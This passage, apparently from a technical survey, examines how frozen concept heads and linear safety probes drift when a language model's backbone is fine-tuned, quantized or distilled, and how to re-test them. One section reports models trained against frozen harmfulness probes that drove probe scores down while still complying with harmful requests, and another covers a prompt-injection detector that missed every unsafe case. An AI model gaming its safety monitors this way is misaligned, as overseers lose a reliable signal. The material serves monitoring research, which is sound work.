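This protection also keeps the backbone from adapting to the task. On the bird photographs, this made Koh and colleagues' sequential model about four percentage points less accurate than their joint model. On the knee x-rays, blocking the task loss didn't increase the error, which was 0.418 for both models. The advantage of joint training on birds also nearly disappeared when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model got 48.2% wrong and the sequential model 49.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

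The joint model's concept error was slightly lower than the sequential model's on the birds (3.1% against 3.4%) and slightly higher on the x-rays (0.543 against 0.527), so these comparisons don't show that the task loss destroys concept meanings whenever it reaches the backbone. But joint training kept the concept loss active throughout, with a weight that Koh and colleagues chose partly to preserve concept accuracy. A team that fine-tunes a model for a new task without concept labels has no concept loss to preserve that accuracy.

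If a side channel that makes up for missing concepts reads the shared backbone and lets gradients through, those gradients can change the backbone despite the stop-gradient. Designers then have to choose between letting the backbone learn the new task and guaranteeing that the concept scores won't change.

### When the loss runs through a frozen head

A strict bottleneck does not give a frozen head this protection without a stop-gradient after the score. Suppose the reply stage has no side channel, so the caution is 0.8·s(x), and fine-tuning trains the model to be more cautious with complaints. If the weight 0.8, w and b are fixed, the backbone can raise the caution only by raising the personal-data score s(x).

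To raise the kettle complaint's score from −0.3 to 1.4, w·f(x) has to increase by 1.7. With w = (2, −1), the smallest change in the activation that does this is (0.68, −0.34), directly along w. The head now flags the complaint, which contains no personal data. In the side-channel example, a concept head at right angles to v would have kept its scores. Here the overlap is 0.8(w·w), which is positive for any head whose weights aren't all zero, so the task loss always acts on the score. Because w is frozen, any adaptation that would have happened there must happen in the backbone or the task head.

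*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a more direct version of this situation by training language models to lower the scores of probes that detect harmful or dishonest text, in the hope of changing the models' behaviour. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. A penalty discouraged changes in the models' answers to ordinary prompts.

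They compared three ways of handling the probe. A *frozen* probe kept its original weights for the whole run. A *continuously updated* probe was trained a little further after each change to the model, on the new activations for the same labelled texts. A *retrained* probe was trained from scratch after each change. In all three cases, gradients passed through the probe's weights while the model was learning, but those weights could change only between model updates.

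With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their score on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful compliance from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The frozen linear probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers until even the harmful ones lay on the harmless side of its threshold. The two groups remained separable, so this was close to an offset shift. New linear probes, fitted after the models had trained against a frozen linear probe, could still distinguish the groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the training.

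Training against continuously updated probes reduced harmful compliance, and probes retrained from scratch gave similar results. The paper concludes that refitting the probe matters more than which weights it starts from. In a separate honesty experiment with Qwen3-14B, training against a continuously updated linear probe raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63, with little change in general ability.

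Behaviour sometimes changed in unintended ways. Models trained on harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often treated a request as harmless, such as a question about cooking, and a large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. A lower probe score therefore didn't guarantee a good answer, even when the probe remained accurate as the model changed.

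Over the run, the updated and retrained linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. This angle may overstate how far the concept's representation moved, because when activations have thousands of dimensions, probes with quite different weights can separate the same examples almost equally well.

The results apply to concept heads, but the pressure on the retailer's personal-data score would usually be weaker and mixed with the pressure on other scores. Lowering the probe's score was the main training objective in these experiments, whereas the task loss in a concept bottleneck model affects a score only as far as the task head uses it. The gradient still takes the same route in both cases, and in the experiments it changed what the probe's output indicated even though the probe's weights stayed constant.

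The concept loss can correct the score through the same route by which the task loss can change it. If engineers still have concept labels during fine-tuning, they can backpropagate the concept loss through the frozen head into the backbone, pulling the activations towards values that give correct concept scores. A stop-gradient before the head would block this correction.

### What blocking the concept loss costs

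A head behind a stop-gradient has to work with features that the backbone learned for other purposes, which can make its concept predictions less accurate. For example, Koh and colleagues' linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier predicted attributes less accurately than the bottleneck models did. A stop-gradient can also reduce accuracy on the main task. Koh and colleagues trained a *multitask* model, in which a concept loss helps shape the backbone but the species prediction doesn't pass through the concepts. Its species error was 16.2%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary classifier. A stop-gradient before the concept heads would have removed that benefit, because the concept loss couldn't have reached the shared features.

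An experiment in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) isolates the effect of the stop-gradient more cleanly, using a different kind of head. The paper adds a *copy head* to a language model. This head predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text and copying the token there. It has no named concept or concept labels, and it trains on the same next-token loss as the ordinary output head. A gate determines how much each head contributes to the prediction.

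They trained three models with 135 million parameters on 20 billion tokens: one without a copy head, one with it, and one with a stop-gradient between the backbone and the copy head. In the last model, the backbone still learned from the loss through the ordinary output head. The table gives the loss in *nats* per token, a unit of prediction error based on the natural logarithm, and a lower loss is better.

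| Model | Loss | Gain from the copy head | Average copy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy head | 2.794 | – | – |
| Copy head | 2.763 | 0.031 | 0.210 |
| Copy head behind a stop-gradient | 2.786 | 0.008 | 0.046 |

The stop-gradient removed about three quarters of the gain. The copy head's weights could still learn, but only from features the backbone had developed for the ordinary output head. The model also came to use the copy head less. Its average copy probability fell from 0.18 early in training to 0.046, but stayed at about 0.21 in the model without the stop-gradient.

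The comparison used one training run per model, but Godey and Artzi point out that even the smaller gain was several times the typical variation between runs in their main experiments.

The loss of three quarters is not an estimate for concept heads. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the copy head's benefit to a weakness of ordinary language-model output heads, which compress the training signal from a large vocabulary into far fewer activations, so most of it never reaches the backbone. The copy head provides a second path that loses less. It brought no improvement when they trained models on individual bytes, with a vocabulary smaller than the number of activations. A concept head might therefore lose much less from a stop-gradient, or lose something different, such as accuracy on rare concepts that the backbone has no other reason to represent.

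The ablation also doesn't measure semantic drift. Godey and Artzi trained the models from scratch, and the copy head's weights, unlike those of a frozen concept head, kept adjusting to the changing backbone.

No published experiment appears to isolate how a stop-gradient affects concept heads when the backbone is later fine-tuned. Such an experiment would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the stop-gradient, freeze their concept heads, and fine-tune both backbones on the same new task. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) comes close by applying a stop-gradient to concept scores, but only in one loss term and only during the original training.

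Tracing the gradients shows which weights can change, but not whether a head trained with a stop-gradient would drift more than one trained without it. With a stop-gradient, the head reads features that the backbone learned for its original task, and fine-tuning may preserve them if the new task also needs them. Without a stop-gradient, the concept loss helps shape the features, so they can be clearer for the head to read, but the new task may not need them once that loss is removed.

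## How far frozen heads degrade in experiments

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much accuracy frozen heads lose when the backbone changes, and their results seem to conflict. In one benchmark, nearly half the heads became clearly less accurate after the backbone was fine-tuned with small adapters. In another study, frozen heads worked about as well as before on models with much heavier training. Most of this evidence comes from linear probes on language models.

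### Quantization and fine-tuning compared

Duan ran the broadest test, covering four heads on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The personal-data head detects names, numbers and similar details, and the harmfulness head detects harmful prompts. The "high-stakes" head separates serious from minor situations in synthetic text. The "refusal-compliance" head separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, using examples from XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that contrasts, for instance, killing a person with killing a Python process.

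Duan trained each head at six layers, five times per layer on different samples of the training data. After freezing the heads, Duan applied 12 kinds of update to the models and scored the same held-out examples again. Each combination of model, head, update, layer and training sample is a *cell*. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. Duan decided beforehand to count an AUC loss of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

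| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

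Across all three kinds of quantization, 1.9% of cells had a large drop. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations nearly the same. Fine-tuning is not designed to do this. Almost the same cells failed whether the LoRA adapter stayed separate or was merged into the weights.

The QLoRA and LoRA figures aren't quite comparable. Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters, one each for general instructions, safety, and rewriting text without personal data. QLoRA looks like the most harmful update, but the extra ten percentage points could come from the quantized model, the safety data, or both.

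The heads differed more than the fine-tuning methods did:

| Head | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the cells behind these figures come from quantization, so the table understates the risk of fine-tuning for every head. Only 16 quantization cells in the whole benchmark had a big drop. Even if all 16 belonged to the personal-data head, 344 of its 420 fine-tuning cells (82%) would still have had one. For refusal-compliance, the share under fine-tuning is at most 12%. Every failure followed fine-tuning, and 43% of the personal-data head's fine-tuning cells failed.

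Duan gives two possible reasons for the weakness of the personal-data head. The first is that details such as a phone number may be encoded in directions in which activations vary little, and fine-tuning may displace those directions more easily than broad ones such as harmfulness. The second is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model directly on text with personal data. This probably explains only a small part of the loss, because in a smaller set of tests with three updates, the head lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of them, including those that trained on safety data. The harmfulness head lost only 0.017 when the adapter trained on personal data.

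AUC can also understate damage at strict thresholds. The high-stakes head lost little AUC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The personal-data head's recall at the same rate fell by 7 points.

Duan's refitted heads recovered a median of 98% of the AUC lost after an update, so the information had usually survived. At that rate, a head whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.76 would return to about 0.848 after refitting. But Duan refitted heads in only 42 cells, and the median doesn't show how poor the recovery was in the worst of them.

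The benchmark also covers fewer separate updates than its size suggests. Duan trained three LoRA adapters and one QLoRA adapter per model, so the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight main training runs, and the merged adapters are copies of the separate ones. When Duan repeated the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median AUC changes differed by at most 0.024. The results are therefore fairly precise for these adapters but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general.

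### Large rotations with little loss of accuracy

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested heads across bigger changes to the backbone. He trained a linear head on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1. The other was the original developer's chat model, made from the same base.

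The heads classify XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe. Tsatsos always tested them on types of prompt they had not been trained on. He also measured the rotation of the *safety direction*, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
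| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but no AUC fell by more than 0.011, and larger rotations did not come with larger AUC losses. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts, so distillation seems to rotate most directions.

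With only 450 prompts, the test can't rule out moderate losses. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger. He repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, another public benchmark, and found changes between −0.015 and +0.053. But the heads' AUC on those prompts was only 0.669 to 0.840 to begin with.

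The heads produced more false positives on the distilled models, even though their AUC stayed stable. On the base models, the heads flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. With the same threshold on the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. This looks like an offset shift, which Shire and Kim also found between released versions of the same models.

### Why the angle overstates the damage

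To compare rotation with accuracy, Tsatsos converts AUC into *class separation*, written d′. This is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81.

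Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and fine-tuning turns the line between their centres by an angle θ away from w. The distance between the centres along w is then multiplied by cos θ, while the spread stays the same. A frozen head should therefore keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a refitted head achieves, or 87% at 30 degrees.

On the distilled models, the cosines were between 0.82 and 0.86, but the frozen heads kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the head's weights, where it can't affect the score. This can leave more separation than the cosine predicts only if the clouds also differ from the round ones that the prediction assumes.

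Suppose w points along the first axis, and the centres of the two classes lie 4 units apart along it, with a spread of 1 unit within each class. After fine-tuning, the centres also differ by 3 units along a second axis. The line between them has turned by 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8), but the frozen head's scores are unchanged, with a separation of 4.

If the spread along the second axis is also 1, a refitted head can use both differences and reach a separation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The frozen head keeps 4/5 of that, as the cosine predicts. But if the spread along the second axis is 6 for both classes, the new difference adds little. A refitted head reaches only √(4² + (3/6)²) ≈ 4.03, so the frozen head keeps 99%.

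Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because the statistical test uses only four values. It also disappears for the chat models, where two of the four frozen heads kept less than the cosine predicts, so an engineer can't rely on the cosine even as a worst-case estimate.

A frozen head can also keep its AUC and still fall behind a refitted one. Tsatsos trained new heads directly on the successors, and in all eight cases they scored higher than the original head did on its base model, so the successors separated the two classes slightly better. On XSTest, the frozen heads scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the refitted ones. The gap was larger on OR-Bench for the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, where the frozen head reached about 0.755 and the refitted one 0.815.

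### Reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted heads during reinforcement learning. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about which task belongs to one of the names. A linear probe predicts the correct task from the model's activations. It chooses among 25 tasks, so the measure is accuracy rather than AUC, and chance accuracy is 4%.

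They applied this test to public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that its developers had trained with rewards for correct code. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy (0.078 of 0.150), compared with a median of 98% in Duan's test.

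The rest of the drop could mean that the model had partly lost the information or now stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The model also answered fewer of these questions correctly, 51% instead of 59% when the prompt contained ten pairs. But the evidence for a loss is weak. In a separate analysis of the code-trained checkpoints, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in the accuracy of refitted probes. The result also comes from a single training run, and the "concept" is unusual because the right answer is a pairing that exists only within one prompt.

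Tsatsos had planned to include models trained with reinforcement learning, but left them out because they had hardly changed. Their activations for a given prompt had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. As expected from a rotation of about one degree, the AUC of the frozen heads changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not report how far the activations moved in their model, so it isn't clear whether greater movement explains the greater loss. Either way, knowing that an update used reinforcement learning is not enough to judge whether a frozen head is safe to use.

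Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, also found that the effect varies between training runs, although they did not test a frozen head. They defined a concept's *axis* as the average direction of the activations for examples that show the concept, such as images with stripes. They then trained Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, using LoRA and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The axes of visual concepts turned by about 13 degrees in the last layer, a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of about 0.026, but hardly moved in the earlier layers.

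This is a small rotation. When Tang and colleagues computed a concept's axis from two separate sets of 50 images, the two axes differed by 0.014 on average, or about 10 degrees. Some of that sampling noise would cancel out if every checkpoint used the same images. In another experiment, they trained a small language model on 500 school maths problems with a different algorithm, GRPO, and the axes of 18 mathematical concepts turned by less than a quarter of a degree on average.

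An axis is only indirect evidence about a concept head. It averages only over examples that show the concept, so it includes everything those images have in common. Tang and colleagues fitted a region around each axis and checked which other images fell inside it. In the language layers of Qwen2-VL, only 50.7% of the images inside showed the concept, where chance was 50%. The axis could therefore stay still while the direction that separates striped images from unstriped ones moves, or the reverse.

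### Concepts that only seem to disappear

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, studied image classifiers, which are closer to the networks in many concept bottleneck models. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on one group of classes and then on others. They tracked the original features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. Each number, or unit, tends to respond to a recognisable pattern, such as furry animals, although nobody chose or labelled it.

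Filus and colleagues trained the autoencoder after the first task, froze it, and applied it to the activations of the later network. Its units were thus in the same position as frozen concept heads. They counted a unit as active if it exceeded its original average on at least 5% of the old images, and sorted the units that had been active into classes:

| Class | What happens to the unit after later training |
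|---|---|
| Retained | It is still active |
| Seemingly deleted | It is no longer active |
| Recovered | It was seemingly deleted, but becomes active again after a linear map from the new activations to the old ones |
| Decodable | It does not recover, but a new linear classifier can predict some of its old responses |
| Lost | It neither recovers nor can be predicted |

Ordinary fine-tuning seemed to delete more units than most methods that try to limit forgetting. One such method, *Learning without Forgetting*, also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. When Filus and colleagues divided 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into two tasks, the linear map recovered nearly all the missing units with this method. Recovery was less complete with ordinary fine-tuning. When they divided Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks, ordinary fine-tuning made the old responses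 harder to predict with each further task. A head that still works after one update may therefore fail after several.

Filus and colleagues found no units that were completely lost, but their criterion for loss is very strict. They count a unit as lost only if the new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is exactly zero. A unit therefore counts as decodable if the classifier makes a single correct detection, even if it misses nearly all the other images.

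The criterion for retained units is also loose, because it depends on how often a unit is active, not on which images activate it. A unit that used to respond to fur and now responds equally often to grass would count as retained. Filus and colleagues found similar patterns in the images that most strongly activated some retained units before and after training, but they checked only selected examples.

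Sparse autoencoders have also shown mixed results when moved from a base language model to its chat version, according to two studies summarised by Tsatsos. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, against 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself, but an autoencoder for the first Gemma 2B model transferred poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders from base models reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and that the original features remained relevant but responded in different patterns. Tsatsos also reports that Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that linear probes from base models often work on the chat versions.

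### Why the results differ

Duan and Tsatsos conflict less than they appear to, partly because both found that frozen heads usually keep their AUC on XSTest prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest in the main experiment, and Duan used it to test the refusal-compliance head, the most stable of Duan's four heads. Duan's result is less certain because this head has the smallest test set of the four.

The losses in Duan's benchmark mostly concern other concepts and prompts. The harmfulness head, which has a similar purpose to Tsatsos's heads but uses a different dataset, had a big drop in at least half of its fine-tuning cells. Tsatsos's second test does not fill this gap, because it applies heads trained on XSTest to OR-Bench prompts. He tested no head for personal data. His results therefore give the retailer little reason to trust its own head after an update.

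AUC exaggerates the contrast between concepts, because a head whose AUC starts near 1 can lose a fair amount of separation before its AUC falls visibly. The personal-data head's median AUC loss was 17 times that of the refusal-compliance head. A rough conversion of the medians to separation (d′), using the bell-curve formula, gives a 31% loss for personal data, from 1.45 to 1.00, and an 8% loss for refusal-compliance, from 3.46 to 3.17. The personal-data head is still more fragile, but by a factor of about four.

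The kind of update matters too, not just the amount of training. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples harmed Tsatsos's heads less than small adapters harmed most of Duan's. One possible explanation is that the successor models in Tsatsos's test had broad training that preserved or sharpened the difference between safe and unsafe requests. Refitted heads improved in every case in that test, which fits this idea. Duan fine-tuned chat models on narrower data, which may have done less to preserve a particular concept. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both kinds of update to the same model and heads.

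The heads in the two studies also read different tokens. Duan's heads read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model's reply. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of plain text. Averaging can reduce drift. If the eight activations moved equally far in unrelated directions, their average would move only about a third as far (1/√8). But in 12 cells where Duan compared heads that read the prompt with heads that read the model's response, the prompt heads lost 0.030 and the response heads lost 0.082, so the last token of the prompt is not an especially bad place to read. Tsatsos ran even the chat models on plain text, so his results don't show how the heads would perform in an ordinary chat.

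Layer choice explains less of the difference. Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the base model's training data, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some that an engineer might avoid. But Tsatsos also tested a simpler head at every layer, and its largest average loss was 0.030. No depth is safe for a frozen head under every update. In Duan's benchmark, LoRA did damage at most depths and QLoRA did the most in the middle layers, while PPO moved the concept axes of Tang and colleagues almost only in the last layer.

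Older studies of smaller language models, which refitted probes or compared clusters of activations, found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on layer depth and pooling. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that fine-tuning changed probe accuracy mostly in higher layers, and that gains at a single summary token became negligible with an average over all tokens. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that lower layers kept general linguistic concepts as higher layers adapted to the new task.

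### From probes to concept bottleneck models

None of these experiments fine-tunes the backbone of a concept bottleneck model under a frozen concept layer. The finding about misalignment applies most directly to that case, because concept heads and probes use the same formula. The image experiments of Filus and colleagues suggest that misalignment also happens outside language models.

The failure rates do not carry over to bottleneck models in the same way. A bottleneck's backbone has trained on the concepts, which can make them easier to separate at the start, as in Koh and colleagues' bird model. The activations then have to move farther before a score crosses the threshold, but fine-tuning without the concept loss may reduce that advantage. Drift can also do more damage in a bottleneck, because a wrong score changes the prediction.

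The large differences between Duan's heads matter especially for models with many concepts. If fine-tuning lowers the AUC of 12 of the bird model's 112 attributes by 0.15 and leaves the other 100 unchanged, the average AUC falls by only 0.016, even though the 12 affected heads may no longer be usable.

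## Testing a head again against held-out concept labels

Engineers can measure how a backbone update affected a head by scoring the head on the same held-out labelled examples with the old and new backbones. This *re-validation* has to cover each head separately, because an average over 112 attributes can hide 12 broken heads. Engineers have to record the old scores before the update, since the old backbone may not be available afterwards.

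### What to settle before the update

The retailer first needs a written definition of "personal data present". Labellers have to know whether a work email address, an order number or the shop's own phone number counts. If they decide these cases differently in March and October, the head's agreement with the labels will change even if its scores stay the same.

The engineers should also choose the pass criterion before seeing any results. Duan set AUC limits before the full experiment and excluded any head whose AUC on the original model was below 0.75, because such a head had little accuracy to lose. For a head in daily use, the criterion should be based on performance at the threshold in use. For example, the retailer might require the head to catch at least 80% of messages with personal data and flag at most 2% of the others on every test set.

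These percentages are hard to interpret until the engineers decide what counts as one alarm, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists among eight things to specify before testing a detector. If a head flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it flags at least one message in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of harmless ten-message conversations. The 40% rate matters if each flag sends the whole conversation to a human reviewer, but not if it only redacts the flagged message.

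### Three sets of labels

The first test set comes from the original distribution, the same kind of messages the head was trained on. It shows whether the head can still detect its concept in such messages.

The second set comes from the *new task's distribution*. For the retailer, these are support transcripts held out from fine-tuning. The drift formula predicts the largest changes on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data, so a test on the original messages alone could miss them. The engineers need to score this set on the old backbone too. Otherwise they can't tell whether a poor result comes from drift or from a kind of message the head never handled well.

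The third set consists of *contrast pairs*, which share most of their wording but differ in the concept:

| Personal data | No personal data |
|---|---|
| "Ring me on 555 0142" | "I rang your shop on 555 0142" |
| "Send it to my flat at 12 Elm Road" | "Is your shop still at 12 Elm Road?" |

A head that responds to digits or street names can't separate these pairs. The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the message with personal data scores higher, where chance is 50%.

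Ordinary negatives are not enough to test a head. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, their frozen head flagged ordinary harmless prompts 1.17 times as often as before, but it flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, 2.18 times as often. Contrast pairs cover only the confusions their writers thought of, so they can also miss an added meaning that the head has acquired.

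All three sets must stay out of the fine-tuning data, but overlap is easy to miss. Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one fine-tuning corpus because their prompts also appeared in the study's own data. They had checked only one prompt per conversation, and later found 763 of their items in other user turns of the adapter's training conversations. The retailer should therefore search whole transcripts.

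The messages that set the threshold must also be separate from those that test it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 5% of 100 harmless prompts, and these flagged between 4% and 9% of new harmless prompts. Such a threshold depends on the few highest-scoring prompts in the sample. Shire and Kim's 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts was near the tenth-highest score, so they averaged their results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

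Gao gives the smallest sample that can support a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, an engineer needs 59 independent negatives, all scoring at or below the threshold. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance of all 59 scoring that low would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The same calculation for a rate of 1% gives 299 negatives. A threshold that no negative exceeds may be so high that the head misses most positives, so a useful test usually needs more negatives.

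### Scoring the same items on both backbones

The comparison itself is simple:

1. Run every test item through the old backbone and store the head's scores.
2. Run the same items through the new backbone, with the same head, threshold, layer and choice of tokens.
3. Compute the same measures for both sets of scores and compare the results item by item.

A new model version may come with a new *chat template*, the fixed text that surrounds each message, and this alone can change the activations. The test should use the live system's format. If the new model also accepts the old format, testing with both helps show whether the template or the weights caused a change. Shire and Kim could not separate the two causes in three of their model pairs.

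Scoring the items twice on an unchanged backbone also helps show how much the results vary without an update. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor. Its activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the head's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. Differences in hardware therefore can't explain a doubling of the false-positive rate.

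### Why AUC is not enough

Many heads convert their score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score before this conversion is a *logit*. Suppose an update lowers every logit by 1.5 and the head flags messages with a probability of at least 0.5:

| Personal data? | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
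| yes | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| no | −0.4 | 0.40 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| no | −2.0 | 0.12 | −3.5 | 0.03 |

Both positives still score above both negatives, so the AUC is still 1. But the second positive's score has dropped from 0.73 to 0.38, and the head now misses it. The head's *recall*, the share of positives it catches, has fallen from 100% to 50%.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't necessarily reveal this failure either. Evaluators usually compute it by finding the threshold that gives the chosen rate on each backbone, as Duan does for rates of 1% and 5%. If all scores fall by 1.5, that threshold also falls by 1.5, and the recall stays the same. The measure is still useful because it shows whether the head ranks positives above the highest-scoring negatives, and a loss there may not show up in AUC. But the engineers also need the recall and the false-positive rate at the old,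 frozen threshold.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If the head gives each of 100 messages a probability of 0.73, about 73 of them should contain personal data. After the shift, it gives the same messages a probability of 0.38, although 73 still contain personal data, so it is off by 35 percentage points. Expected calibration error, which Duan also records, groups items by predicted probability and averages the gaps across groups, with more weight on larger groups.

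Shire and Kim measured how often a test based on AUC misses threshold failures across 156 combinations of model pair, dataset and layer. They counted a head as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. A rule based on two of Duan's AUC criteria caught only 1.9% of the damaged cases. Duan designed these criteria to find heads that rank badly, so a team that uses them alone would miss most of these changes in false-positive rate.

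A detector can also have a high AUC even if it was never useful at its threshold. Gao tested a detector for *prompt injection*, in which text from a tool instructs an AI agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The detector ranked single attempts by the agent with an AUC of 0.92. But with ten attempts per case and a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The exact figure is uncertain because Gao had required at least 40 such cases for a reliable result.

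The test must use the same threshold as the head does in practice, because a head can pass at one threshold and fail at another after the same update. At a 1% target, the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons. At a 5% target, it changed by less than a factor of two in five of those 11.

### Distinguishing drift from chance

Because both backbones score the same items, the engineers can compare the results item by item. Suppose the retailer tests 400 messages, 200 with personal data and 200 without. The head classified 368 correctly before the update and 344 after it. The update introduced 36 new errors and corrected 12 old ones.

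*McNemar's test* uses only these 48 messages. If the update had no overall effect on accuracy, losses and gains should be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 12)² / 48 = 24² / 48 = 12

which gives a p-value of about 0.0005. A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about once in 2,000 tests. If the engineers ignored the pairing and compared 92% with 86% as if they came from different messages, the p-value would be about 0.007. The paired test is more sensitive here because it leaves out the messages on which both versions agree.

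The test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives a statistic of 11.0 here and a p-value of about 0.0009. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that treats each changed item as a coin toss, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007. The exact version is safer when few items change.

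*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided exact test of whether a change to a language model has made it less accurate. It also reports that answers often flip even when nobody has optimised the model. These flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they add to both b and c and don't by themselves suggest a decline.

Overall accuracy does not show whether the errors are on positives or negatives, so the engineers should test the two separately. Suppose 30 of the 36 losses and three of the 12 gains are messages with personal data. The head then detects 27 fewer of the 200 such messages, so recall has fallen by 13.5 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic for these messages alone is 27²/33 = 22. Among the other messages, the head lost six and gained nine, a difference that chance could easily explain.

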